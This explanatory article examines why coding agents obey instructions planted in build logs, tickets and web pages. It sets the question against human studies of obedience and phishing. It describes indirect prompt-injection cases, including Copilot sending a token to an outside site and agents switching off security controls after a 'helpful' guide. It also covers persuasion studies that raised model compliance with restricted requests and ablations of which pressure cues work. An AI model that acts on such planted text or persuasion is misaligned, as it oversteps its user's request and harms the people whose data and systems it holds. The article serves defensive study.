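# Why coding agents obey instructions embedded in error messages and tool output

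## How a coding agent reads errors and tool output

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, reading the results and deciding the next step. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. If a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, it opens files, runs commands and edits code, often with nobody monitoring it. Most of what it reads is tool output, meaning any text a tool returns, such as command results, logs, error messages, web pages and tickets. Outsiders can insert text into much of this output, and agents sometimes follow instructions planted there. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer affects what could prevent it.

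### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs on a developer's machine. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which either writes a final message to the user, ending the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that runs the tests. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends whatever text comes back to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

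The model only produces text; the harness carries out the actions. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a log line the agent read in its third round is still in the input in its fortieth, and it stays there when the user types the next request. It drops out only if the conversation gets too long and the harness replaces the history with a summary, and even then part of it may remain in the summary.

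Some tools come with the agent, and users add others, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, such as ones for looking up a ticket or querying a database, and a client inside the agent's application calls them. Anthropic released the standard in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

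MCP brings text from more people into the prompt. For example, an agent connected to a ticket system reads what customers typed into the tickets. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that its own shell commands can reach, does not cover MCP tools. Each MCP server has to supply its own safeguards.

### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

Every message in the prompt has a role, a label that marks where the text came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, and assistant messages from the model. Tool messages hold text that a program generated. The application, not the model, sets the label.

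GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* shows a request from the code editor to the server, in which each message has its own field with its role label beside it. The server merges these messages into a single text. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, for example, special markers open and close each message, and the name of the role comes right after the opening marker. Software then converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and the model receives them as one long sequence.

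The only things that separate a line in an error log from a user's request are a few tokens earlier in the input and how the model learned to interpret them in training. A database can receive commands and customer data through separate channels, so that the data never run as a command, but a standard language model receives both through the same channel.

AI companies use an instruction hierarchy to set which text a model should obey: system text outranks user text, and tool output is information rather than commands. They publish this rule and train their models to follow it, but nothing in the token sequence enforces it. The published versions differ on when a model may follow instructions in tool output. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system over developer over user over tool, and lets the model follow a lower-ranking instruction if it doesn't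 conflict with anything above it. The *Model Spec* is stricter. It puts tool messages in the lowest class, with "no authority", and treats any instruction in them as information unless someone higher up has delegated authority to the source. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly treats instructions inside tool results, documents or search results as facts for Anthropic's models to weigh when working out what the user would want.

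These versions give different results for many planted instructions, which are instructions an outsider has put into text the agent will read while working for its user. For example, a line in a log that asks for a small change to some unrelated file may contradict nothing the user said. The agent could make the change under a plain ranking, but the stricter rule requires a reason that traces back to the user, and there is none.

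### Why "never follow tool output" fails

Forbidding a coding agent to act on any tool output would stop it from obeying instructions embedded there, but would also make it useless. Programming tools constantly give advice, and programmers relied on it long before agents existed. When a programmer tries to push a new branch that has no destination, Git prints the command that will work. The Rust compiler often prints corrected code under an error. The package manager npm reports known security holes in a project's dependencies and gives the command that fixes them. A test runner shows the expected value beside the actual one, which in practice is a request to make them match.

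The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed around this habit. Its tool specification separates malformed requests, which a model can rarely fix, from errors that occur while a tool runs. Errors of the second kind should contain feedback that helps the model correct itself and try again, and the specification asks applications to pass them on to the model. An MCP design proposal, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, explains the reasoning with a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. If the application withholds the error message, the model can't learn what went wrong. The proposal reports that the code editor Cursor typically sent the same bad date three times. When the model receives the message, it can change the date and finish the job. The proposal gives no measured completion rates, so the size of the gain is unknown, but the mechanism is convincing.

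Project files raise the same difficulty. Many code repositories contain a README file, which explains the project, and an AGENTS file, which gives directions to coding agents. An agent opens both with a tool, so both arrive as tool output. OpenAI still expects a coding assistant to act in line with them, and with relevant comments in the code, when a user asks for a new feature. The *Model Spec* reconciles this with tool output having "no authority" by treating the user's request as an implied delegation, because someone who asks for a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's conventions.

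That leaves the agent to judge how far the delegation stretches, and the guidance is a set of rules of thumb:

- ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task;
- follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk;
- ask first when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage;
- in the remaining cases make a best guess, and say so prominently in the final answer.

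How much trust text deserves also depends on where it came from. An AGENTS file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Anthropic likewise allows its models to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. It is sensible to believe what a compiler reports about the code, but not to obey every sentence in the build log, because not all of the log comes from the compiler.

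### A failed build

In an invented example, a volunteer who maintains a running club's website asks a coding agent to find out why the build fails and fix it. The agent runs the build command and gets back about sixty lines of text. Near the top, the compiler reports that the results page calls a function named `formatTme`, which does not exist, and on the next line it suggests `formatTime`, which is defined elsewhere in the project. About forty lines later, among the installation notices from third-party packages, one line is a request for any AI agent reading the log to add a sentence to the club's README crediting the package's author.

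| Text in the output | Who wrote it? | Does it serve the request? | What would it cost if wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: the function does not exist | The compiler, from the club's own code | Yes, it is what the volunteer asked to know | A few wasted minutes |
| Suggested fix: use `formatTime` | The compiler, by looking for similar names | Very probably | One bad line of code, easy to see and undo |
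| Planted instruction: add a credit | The author of a third-party package | No, the build passes or fails regardless | An odd sentence in a README |

A sensible agent checks that `formatTime` does what the results page needs, corrects the spelling, runs the build again and leaves the README alone. It might also tell the volunteer about the odd request.

A build log can have dozens of authors, but the whole log reaches the agent in a single message with the role label "tool". That label identifies the channel that delivered the text, not who wrote it. The agent has to infer who wrote each line from its position, its wording and general knowledge of how build tools behave, and an outsider who can print to the log can imitate most of those signs.

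The agent can identify the planted line in this example mainly by its irrelevance, but only because the line is so clumsy. If it had claimed that the build fails because of a missing setting, and had asked the agent to change that setting, it would have looked like a second diagnosis. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a similar real attack, in which text in a bug report presented access to private files as a step in fixing the bug. To judge such an instruction, the agent needs evidence from another source, such as the configuration files or a test build. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support, since a tool output can shape a decision without giving any support for it.

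Asking how much harm an instruction could do is more reliable, since the agent can do that without knowing who wrote it. Adding a credit to a README is trivial. If the log line had instead asked the agent to send the club's membership list to an outside address, the disclosure could not be undone, and doubt about who wrote the line would be reason enough to stop and ask.

### Indirect prompt injection and its measurement

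The planted line in the build log is a mild case of indirect prompt injection, an attack that steers an agent through a planted instruction instead of the user's own message. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the name and the idea in a 2023 paper on applications that feed retrieved text to a language model. They showed that an attacker could steer the model without communicating with it directly, by leaving text where the application would later retrieve it.

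In tests from May 2025, a GitHub security researcher asked Copilot, a coding agent, what a bug report contained. Instead of summarizing the report, the agent followed instructions inside it, reading an access token from a local file and sending it to an outside website without asking the user for confirmation. GitHub has since blocked that method, and newer models have replaced the ones in the test. The researcher also found that models often did not follow such instructions right away, and that the wording made a difference.

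Whether an agent follows a planted instruction varies with the wording and from run to run, so researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the agent does what the instruction asks. If an agent adds the unwanted credit in 30 of 200 runs, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on the model, harness, task, wording, and requested action, so a result from one setup does not easily carry over to another. In one set of tests that Maloyan and Namiot summarize, the instructions were planted in code editors' configuration files. The rate was lowest, at 41%, for attempts to gain lasting access and highest, at 84%, for attempts to extract data.

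A low attack success rate can also mislead. An attacker who succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. An agent that ignored all tool output would score zero but never fix the running club's website, so the rate means little unless the tester also reports how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

### Three explanations

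There are three possible explanations for why agents that have learned the instruction hierarchy still break it. Agents may respond to social pressure as people do, so that authoritative or urgent text makes them more likely to comply, much as it does with people reading a fraudulent email. Another possibility is role confusion, in which the model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, regardless of its label. Training may also have taught agents to treat an error as something to act on, which would give error messages an implicit authority the same words would lack elsewhere.

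## What authority and urgency do to people

If agents respond to social pressure as people do, we should compare their behavior with people's. Psychologists have run experiments on obedience to orders since the early 1960s and, more recently, on phishing, in which an attacker sends a message impersonating a trusted sender to get a click or a password. Authority cues and urgency cues appear in both lines of research. An authority cue is wording or formatting that suggests the source has the right to give orders. An urgency cue is wording that sets a deadline or threatens a loss unless the reader acts at once.

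### When deference becomes a bias

Deferring to authority is often sensible, as when a nurse relies on a doctor's training and gives the prescribed dose. To compare people with agents, we define a bias as a change in compliance with the same request, caused by a cue that carries no evidence about whether the request is legitimate.

A cue carries evidence only if it is more common, or less common, among legitimate requests than among illegitimate ones. Suppose the agent obeys the planted line in the running club's build log in 15% of runs. A tester then adds a claim that the line comes from the club's own maintainer. Anyone who can print to the log can type that claim, so it is worth next to nothing as evidence. If compliance rises to 25%, the bias is 10 percentage points:

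bias = P(comply | request with the cue) − P(comply | same request without the cue)

Varying a message's authority without also changing its request is hard. An email from a tax office demanding payment has more authority than one from a shop offering a discount, but it also asks for something else and gives a different reason, and any of these differences could explain a gap in click rates. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* avoids this problem. Participants played assistant physicians who could see earlier doctors' diagnoses in a patient's record, and the experimenters varied the doctors' rank separately from the quality of the information behind the diagnoses. Few studies of obedience or phishing are as careful, so most show how often people comply but not how much of that compliance a cue explains.

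### Telephoned orders in two hospital studies

An agent can't see the source of a planted instruction. The nearest human case is a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, which Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes. A caller using the name "Dr Smith" telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met this doctor. The caller asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten from the medicine cabinet, although the label set the daily maximum at 10 mg. Hospital rules did not allow medication on a telephoned order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. The caller claimed to be in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the form about ten minutes later.

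Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. It was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before a patient received any. Only one nurse had questioned who the caller was. When Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital, 31 predicted they would refuse.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a dose a doctor ordered must be safe. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. For many of them the call was an ordinary part of the job, and they didn't check the dose against the label. The usual reading, that the nurses gave up their own judgment to an authority, is therefore incomplete.

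Hofling's study also can't measure how much the doctor's title and the claim of hurry biased the nurses toward obeying, because every nurse heard both and none received the same order without them.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 under conditions closer to everyday practice. They telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, and only two prepared to give it.

| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
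|---|---|---|
| Name the caller gave | A doctor the nurses had never met | A real physician the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented for the study | Valium, which the nurses knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | Nurses free to consult them |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Three conditions changed at once, so the study can't show which of them mattered. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, credits the chance to talk to colleagues, but the study gives no more reason to credit that than the nurses' familiarity with the drug. The caller's name is the least likely explanation, because a physician the nurses knew should have had more authority than a stranger, yet compliance fell sharply. The other two changes each gave the nurses something besides the caller's word to check the order against.

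A more recent result falls between the two. Simply Psychology reports a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order. Exactly half followed it. Teams were more likely to do so when members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically, but the study did not randomly assign either factor. It also had no comparison teams given the same order by a junior colleague.

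### Authority at a distance

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" electric shocks of increasing strength, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied the conditions across 23 versions, most with 40 participants or fewer. Textbooks usually compare these versions in pairs. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, to estimate which features of the situation were associated with obedience.

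Participants obeyed less when the experimenter was out of the room. In the standard version, with the experimenter present, 25 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. That fell to 9 of 40 when the experimenter was called away and left a telephone number, and to 15 of 40 when the experimenter left recorded instructions. Across the pooled data, with other features held constant, the experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience by about two thirds. An explicit order mattered even more. In the three versions that let participants or their peers choose the shock level, 12 of 100 people reached the maximum, compared with 49% in the other versions.

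Signs of status had much less effect. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 19 of 40 participants obeyed. At Yale, 26 of 40 had obeyed in the matching version, and 20 of 40 obeyed when he repeated it with different actors. The second Yale result is almost the same as Bridgeport's, though textbooks use the first as evidence that a prestigious setting adds authority. Haslam and colleagues found no effect of the setting. Obedience didn't depend on a scientist being in charge either. When an apparent fellow participant took over and chose the shock levels, 11 of 20 people still went to the maximum.

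These data are old and have known faults. The experimenter often departed from the script, and many participants doubted the shocks were real. But high obedience is not just a product of the period. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 of 40 participants in the standard role pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts.

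Milgram's participants mostly stopped obeying an authority who had left the room, while Hofling's nurses obeyed one they had never seen. A plausible reason is that the nurses gave medication on doctors' orders every day, whereas giving electric shocks was unfamiliar to Milgram's participants. No experiment has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, an order from a distance is most dangerous when it looks like the next step in a familiar task, which is how an instruction in a build log looks to a coding agent.

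Two other experiments come closer to isolating the authority cue. In a 1974 field study by Leonard Bickman, people obeyed someone in a guard's uniform more than someone in civilian clothes, whether or not the person giving the order stayed to watch. But a uniform is some evidence of real authority, since most people who wear one have the job that goes with it, and it is harder to fake than a line of text.

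*Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports studies in which participants did an online version of Milgram's task. The only difference between groups was whether the experimenters described the task as advancing neuroscience or social science. The researchers reasoned that people follow harmful instructions because they identify with the project, and that neuroscience looks more like real science to them. The neuroscience group completed more of the task in the first two studies, but not in the third. A prestigious label can therefore increase compliance with the same task, but the effect was inconsistent even across similar experiments by one team.

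### Authority and deadlines in phishing emails

Phishing research takes much of its vocabulary from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* (Sharevski and Jachim, 2022) summarizes his six principles of persuasion. Under authority, people comply with requests from figures such as doctors or politicians. Under scarcity, an offer seems more valuable when its availability is limited. A deadline applies scarcity to time. The other four principles are commitment, liking, reciprocation and social proof, the tendency to copy others.

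Legitimate senders use the same persuasion principles as phishers. Sharevski and Jachim built a set of test emails that paired a phishing email with a legitimate one for each principle or combination of principles. In a set like that, readers can't use an official tone or a limited offer to tell which email is fraudulent.

The three earlier studies they review disagree about which principles of persuasion work. One found people highly susceptible to authority, and less so to liking and social proof. Another found that authority and scarcity worked better on younger people, and liking and reciprocation on older ones. In the third, scarcity and reciprocation got people to open a phishing website. Part of the disagreement may come from the lures, the stories used in phishing messages to get people to click. A lure about a tax refund and one about a parcel differ in much more than their principle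 of persuasion. Click rates also varied widely between lures in a large training trial in San Diego.

In *Creative Persuasion* (2018), Rajivan and Gonzalez recruited 105 online participants to play attackers. Each wrote eight phishing emails and ticked the strategies used in each from a list of 14. Another 340 participants, who did not know the study was about phishing, then played an office assistant sorting a manager's inbox, which held ten of these phishing emails and ten genuine ones. For each email, they chose one of five actions, from responding immediately to deleting it and blocking the sender. Five people judged each phishing email.

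A regression estimated how each strategy related to the response, controlling for the others. A positive number means recipients were more inclined to respond. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Strategy the attacker reported | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate a problem, failure or loss | +1.05 | +0.31 to +1.79 |
| Express a shared interest | +1.02 | +0.12 to +1.92 |
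| Sound like a friend | +0.90 | +0.06 to +1.74 |
| Send a notification or reminder | +0.82 | +0.09 to +1.55 |
| Sound like an authority | +0.71 | −0.05 to +1.47 |
| Set a deadline | −0.27 | −1.00 to +0.46 |
| Offer a deal | −1.80 | −2.58 to −1.02 |

Announcing a failure was the strongest positive predictor of success. Authority also predicted success. Rajivan and Gonzalez count that result as statistically significant, but it is borderline because its range just includes zero. Deadlines did not predict success, but their range is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction, so this is weak evidence that deadlines don't work.

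The attackers chose their own strategies, and an email that announced a failure also differed from other emails in its topic, sender and request, so none of these numbers measures a bias as defined above. Attackers who began from a sample email about changing a password because of an account problem did worse than average, so the effect of announcing a failure evidently depends on the story around it. Rajivan and Gonzalez suggest that announcing a failure works through loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but they did not test that.

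Their analysis also splits up what most people would call urgency. An email warning that an account will be closed unless the reader acts by tonight contains a failure, a threat and a deadline. The study scored the failure and the deadline separately, but dropped threats and other negative emotion from the regression because they overlapped too much with other strategies, especially failure. The threatened loss may be what persuades readers, with the deadline adding little.

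The usual explanation for why urgency should work is that it diverts attention. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) write in *Informing, simulating experience, or both* that urgent wording pushes readers to act on impulse and draws their attention away from signs of fraud. They cite this as background to an experiment on training, which did not vary the wording.

If lost attention is the mechanism, other distractions should also make people worse at spotting phishing. Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* with 50 students, who judged emails on one screen while steering simulated trains on another. Detection did not get worse as the train task grew from two tracks to three and then four, and if anything it improved slightly. Students who were better at recognizing telltale features detected more phishing (54% against 46%),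 regardless of workload.

This result is weaker than it looks because every student met the easy condition first and the hard one last, so practice could have canceled out the harm from distraction. The students also knew that they were looking for suspicious emails, which people at work usually don't, and they could slow down whenever the trains needed attention. Still, a 2022 medical simulation by Violato and colleagues, which Simply Psychology summarizes, points the same way. In it, 59 students watched an actor playing a senior anesthesiologist persist with a failing procedure. Students under a heavier mental load challenged the doctor more often, which the researchers had not expected.

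Measuring a bias from urgency would require sending people the same request with and without a deadline, and none of these studies did that. Even then, a null result would be hard to interpret. Many people have learned to associate deadlines with phishing emails, so a deadline may hurry some readers and warn others, and the two effects could cancel out.

### ClickFix, or fake errors for people

People also obey instructions in error messages, and criminals exploit this on a large scale. In a ClickFix attack, a web page or attachment shows a fake error message or verification check, with instructions that get the person to copy and run a command. Krebs on Security's *ClickFix* (2025) shows an email attachment that looks like a Microsoft Word document, covered by an error box with a button offering the fix. In August 2026, Microsoft described how attackers persuade Mac users to paste the command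 into Terminal, the program for typing commands to the computer.

The Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix* (2025) explains that the attack bypasses security defenses by tricking users into running malicious scripts themselves. An attacker without access to a machine can exploit a coding agent in much the same way, by planting an instruction for the agent to carry out with its own access.

Microsoft (2025) reported in August that ClickFix campaigns targeted thousands of business and personal devices around the world every day. ClickFix became the most common way for attackers to gain initial access, according to SC Media's summary of Microsoft's annual security report for 2025. These figures show that the method works, but they don't include the share of people who ran the command after seeing it. There was also no comparison group that saw the same command without an error message, so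 we can't tell from ClickFix how much the error format increases compliance.

The two organizations' explanations for its success don't depend on rank or haste. Microsoft points to people's tendency to solve minor technical problems, and the Center for Internet Security points to their familiarity with CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to check that a visitor is human. Both describe a habit of clearing an obstacle to get back to work. That habit fits the failure result in *Creative Persuasion* and resembles the idea that agents give error messages an implicit authority. An agent that obeys a fake error could therefore be acting like a person without responding to social pressure.

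A variant that Microsoft (2026) identified in January actually crashes the victim's browser, then offers the malicious command as a way to restore it. A careful person who checks for a fault will find one. But a real fault is no evidence that the proposed remedy is right, and checking the remedy takes a different kind of knowledge. UCLA Health, a hospital system, advises its staff never to paste in code unless they fully understand what it does. Most office workers don't understand shell commands the way Rank and Jacobson's nurses understood Valium.

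### What a human-like agent would do

The human evidence suggests that the effect of authority depends heavily on the situation. People followed an unverified order when it fitted their routine and they had no easy way to judge it, but most refused when they knew the drug and could ask a colleague. An agent that resembled people in this respect would be easier to sway with official-sounding text when it could not check the request independently, and harder to sway when it knew the command well or could look at the configuration files. If official wording instead increased compliance by the same amount in every situation, the agent would differ from people. Persuasion tests on language models need to vary the opportunity to check as well as the wording to distinguish these two patterns.

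The human studies don't support a firm prediction about urgency. Hofling's caller combined urgency with a doctor's title, so the study can't separate their effects. Deadlines had no clear effect in *Creative Persuasion*, and extra workload did not make the students worse at spotting phishing. If a deadline alone made an agent comply much more often, the comparison with people would not explain why.

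## First view: agents respond to social pressure as people do

In this view, a planted instruction that sounds official or urgent works on a coding agent for much the same reason a phishing email works on an office worker. The best-known version is the "parahuman" thesis of a group that includes Robert Cialdini and researchers at the Wharton School. They argue that language models lack human motives but still respond to social persuasion much as people do.

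### How training could teach deference

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) traces this behavior to two stages of training. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human-written text, in which people defer to experts, return favors, keep their commitments, hurry when time is short and treat members of their own group more leniently than strangers. To predict such text well, the model has to learn which responses usually follow which social cues.

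Companies then fine-tune the model on human ratings of its answers. Raters prefer answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative, so this stage trains the model to behave like a socially competent person. Socially competent people give in to social pressure, and the model may learn to do the same.

This account explains why software would respond to rank or a deadline even though it has no job to lose. It also predicts that models from different companies will share the weakness, since they learn from similar text and similar ratings. It gives no reason to expect that letting a model reason before it answers will remove the weakness, because the model already learned the pattern during training.

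In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, Meincke and Shapiro also reported that a model was more likely to comply with a request when told that a survey of people favored it. A survey of AIs had no effect. One would expect this of a model that learned from human text, in which people follow other people. However, Meincke and Shapiro gave no figures for the result.

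### Seven principles and 126,000 conversations

The main evidence is an experiment that Meincke and colleagues published in PNAS in May 2026. They tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each conversation contained a request for help with one of six regulated substances. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so that compliance could rise or fall.

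For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. Six are the ones phishing researchers use, and the seventh is unity, a sense of shared identity. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total. Another language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people.

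Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
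| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Authority and scarcity are the most relevant to planted instructions, but both had below-average effects. Commitment, in which the model first answers an easier request, accounts for about a third of the total increase. Without it, the average increase falls from 16 points to about 12.

The authority prompts come close to measuring bias as defined earlier. In the published example, a famous scientist asks the question in one version and a stranger asks it in the other. Anyone can type a famous name, so the 10-point difference is a fair estimate of the bias.

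Compliance also depended heavily on things other than persuasion. Across the control prompts it ranged from 19% to 57%, a larger difference than almost any persuasion technique produced, even though the models and substances were the same. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was just the bare question, and models complied with it 47% of the time. They complied 35% of the time when the prompt named a famous scientist, which was more often than when it named a stranger but less often than with the bare question. This may be because models treat an invented scene as more suspicious than a direct question.

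The scarcity prompts are harder to interpret. They were written as requests to software, and the persuasive version included a status field with a countdown to a shutdown, while the control had no status field. The field added a realistic technical detail as well as time pressure, and either could have produced the 9-point difference. A version with the field but no countdown would have separated the two effects.

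Dolan reports that the researchers had to place the countdown among dull details, because newer models that detected a persuasion tactic complied far less. Meincke and Shapiro see this as another human trait, since people also resist when they notice manipulation. That may be right, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If both a rise and a fall in compliance count as human-like, proponents of the thesis have to specify in advance when each will happen.

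### Why the effect was larger in 2025

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier, preliminary experiment, with 28,000 conversations on an older model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to help with a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%, more than twice the increase in the later study.

When the request was for an insult, the model complied 72% of the time if the prompt named a famous AI developer and 32% of the time if it named someone who knew nothing about AI. A 60-second limit raised compliance with the same request from 13% to 85%. This second comparison is cleaner than the later one with the countdown because its control prompt also mentioned time, telling the model it had an unlimited amount. The result is the strongest evidence in either study that a deadline alone can sway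 a model, but the request was trivial and companies have long since replaced the model.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* points out that newer models seem harder to persuade. But the researchers changed the model, the requests, the prompts and the scoring between studies, so the drop in persuasion's effect from about 39 points to 16 doesn't measure progress in the models alone. They attribute the larger effect in the earlier study to its smaller model, which lacked reasoning, and to an easier request.

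They also warn against using their results to rank the principles, because each one's effect depended heavily on its wording. Unity added 22 points on average, but for one substance, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister instead of a stranger. Differently worded authority prompts might have a larger effect than these unity prompts. For the same reason, 10 points is not a reliable estimate of authority's effect on language models in general, let alone on coding agents.

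### Nudges in an online grocery store

When an agent gives in to persuasion, it acts rather than just producing text as a chatbot does. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser by reading pages and clicking. They rebuilt the online grocery store from a 2021 experiment on people and had 3,600 agents shop there for a meal with friends. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

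Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. For a third of the agents, the store had already selected one product in each pair. Another third saw a label marking one product as highest in customer satisfaction, and the rest saw neither nudge. The researchers switched the favored product for half of the agents, so if a nudge had no effect, agents would choose the favored product 50% of the time. Half of the agents ran with reasoning off and half with it set to high.

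| Condition | Chose the favored product, reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made the agents less likely to accept the preselected product but more likely to follow the label. The rate of following the label rose only two percentage points because it was already 96%, but the odds rose by about 70%. The increase came mainly from the smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which went from 91% to 99%.

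Halimeh and colleagues report that both nudges influenced the agents more than they had influenced the people in the 2021 experiment. The researchers recruited no new participants, so they compared agents using a translated copy of the store with published results for people using the German original. How much those people liked effortful thought was only weakly and inconsistently related to how much the nudges affected them. The researchers caution that turning on a model's reasoning is not the same as comparing people who differ in temperament.

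The label is a doubtful example of social pressure. The user in this experiment wanted tomatoes and had no stated preference between two kinds, so a report that customers liked one of them better was a good reason to buy it. By that standard, the agents that reasoned more made slightly better use of the available information. Preselection gives a shopper much less information about the product, and reasoning in Gemini 3.5 Flash cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is about chance. The nudge with the least evidence behind it was the one reasoning weakened, which counts somewhat against the idea that reasoning can't change these habits.

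### A website that helps before it attacks

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on text that an outsider controls, which is much closer to the case of the running club's build log. In their scenarios, an agent with an ordinary company task searches the web and finds a guide. The guide's first five pages give correct instructions, which the agent can check by running them. The last page presents an action that the user never asked for, such as turning off a security control, as the next required step. The agent can always finish the task without this action.

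That last page applies four kinds of pressure at once: an institutional rule, a shortcut, a threatened loss and a deadline. The site also carries official-looking branding. Across 56 scenarios, the attack success rate was 85.7% for Codex running GPT-5.5, 67.9% for ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% for Qwen Code running Qwen3.7-Plus. Four established injection methods had average success rates between 20% and 32%.

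These rates look higher than they would in a single run, because Xu and colleagues gave each scenario up to two tries and counted a success if either worked. If the tries were independent, the rate per try for Codex is between 62% and 86%.

The experiment does not separate the effects of the four kinds of pressure. Xu and colleagues started with the complete attack and removed one component at a time:

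| Version of the attack | ZCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.9% | 85.7% |
| Without the institutional rule | 41% | 12.5% |
| Without the shortcut | 54% | 27% |
| Without the threatened loss | 43% | 18% |
| Without the deadline | 48% | 21% |
| Without official branding | 43% | 29% |

On Codex, the five drops add up to 321 points, although the complete attack's rate was only 85.7%, so the components evidently depend on one another. Removing the deadline cut the rate from 86% to 21%, so the deadline mattered a great deal when combined with a rule, a shortcut, a threat and branding. Xu and colleagues didn't test a page with only a deadline or a page with no pressure at all, so their results don't show how much a deadline would add to an otherwise plain instruction.

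The experiments did vary how much help came before the attack. On Codex, the attack with all the pressure but no earlier help succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios. A standard method that fits its instruction to the surrounding page succeeded in 23.2%, so the pressure seems to have added very little by itself. After five rounds of help, the standard method succeeded in 32.1% of scenarios and the full attack in 85.7%. On ZCode, however, five rounds of help raised the standard method's success rate from 25.0% to 55.4%, not far below that of the full attack.

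People also trust those who have helped them, so this fits the parahuman thesis. A sensible reasoner would also do this up to a point, since a source that has been right five times is more likely to be right again. The mistake is to treat a record of accuracy as permission to act. Xu and colleagues describe the failure in similar terms and say they cannot show that agents have the psychology of human trust.

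*Under the Influence* (2026) describes a related failure in six frontier models that worked with a malicious adviser. The models could judge the adviser's intentions accurately when asked, but they still followed the advice. Some of the nurses in Hofling's study likewise noticed that the dose was too high and went to give it anyway.

The human studies suggested that authority influences people most when they can't check the order. Xu and colleagues deliberately used rules, deadlines and threats that the agents couldn't verify. They did not build a version in which the agents could look up the rule or the deadline, so their results can't show whether agents share this pattern.

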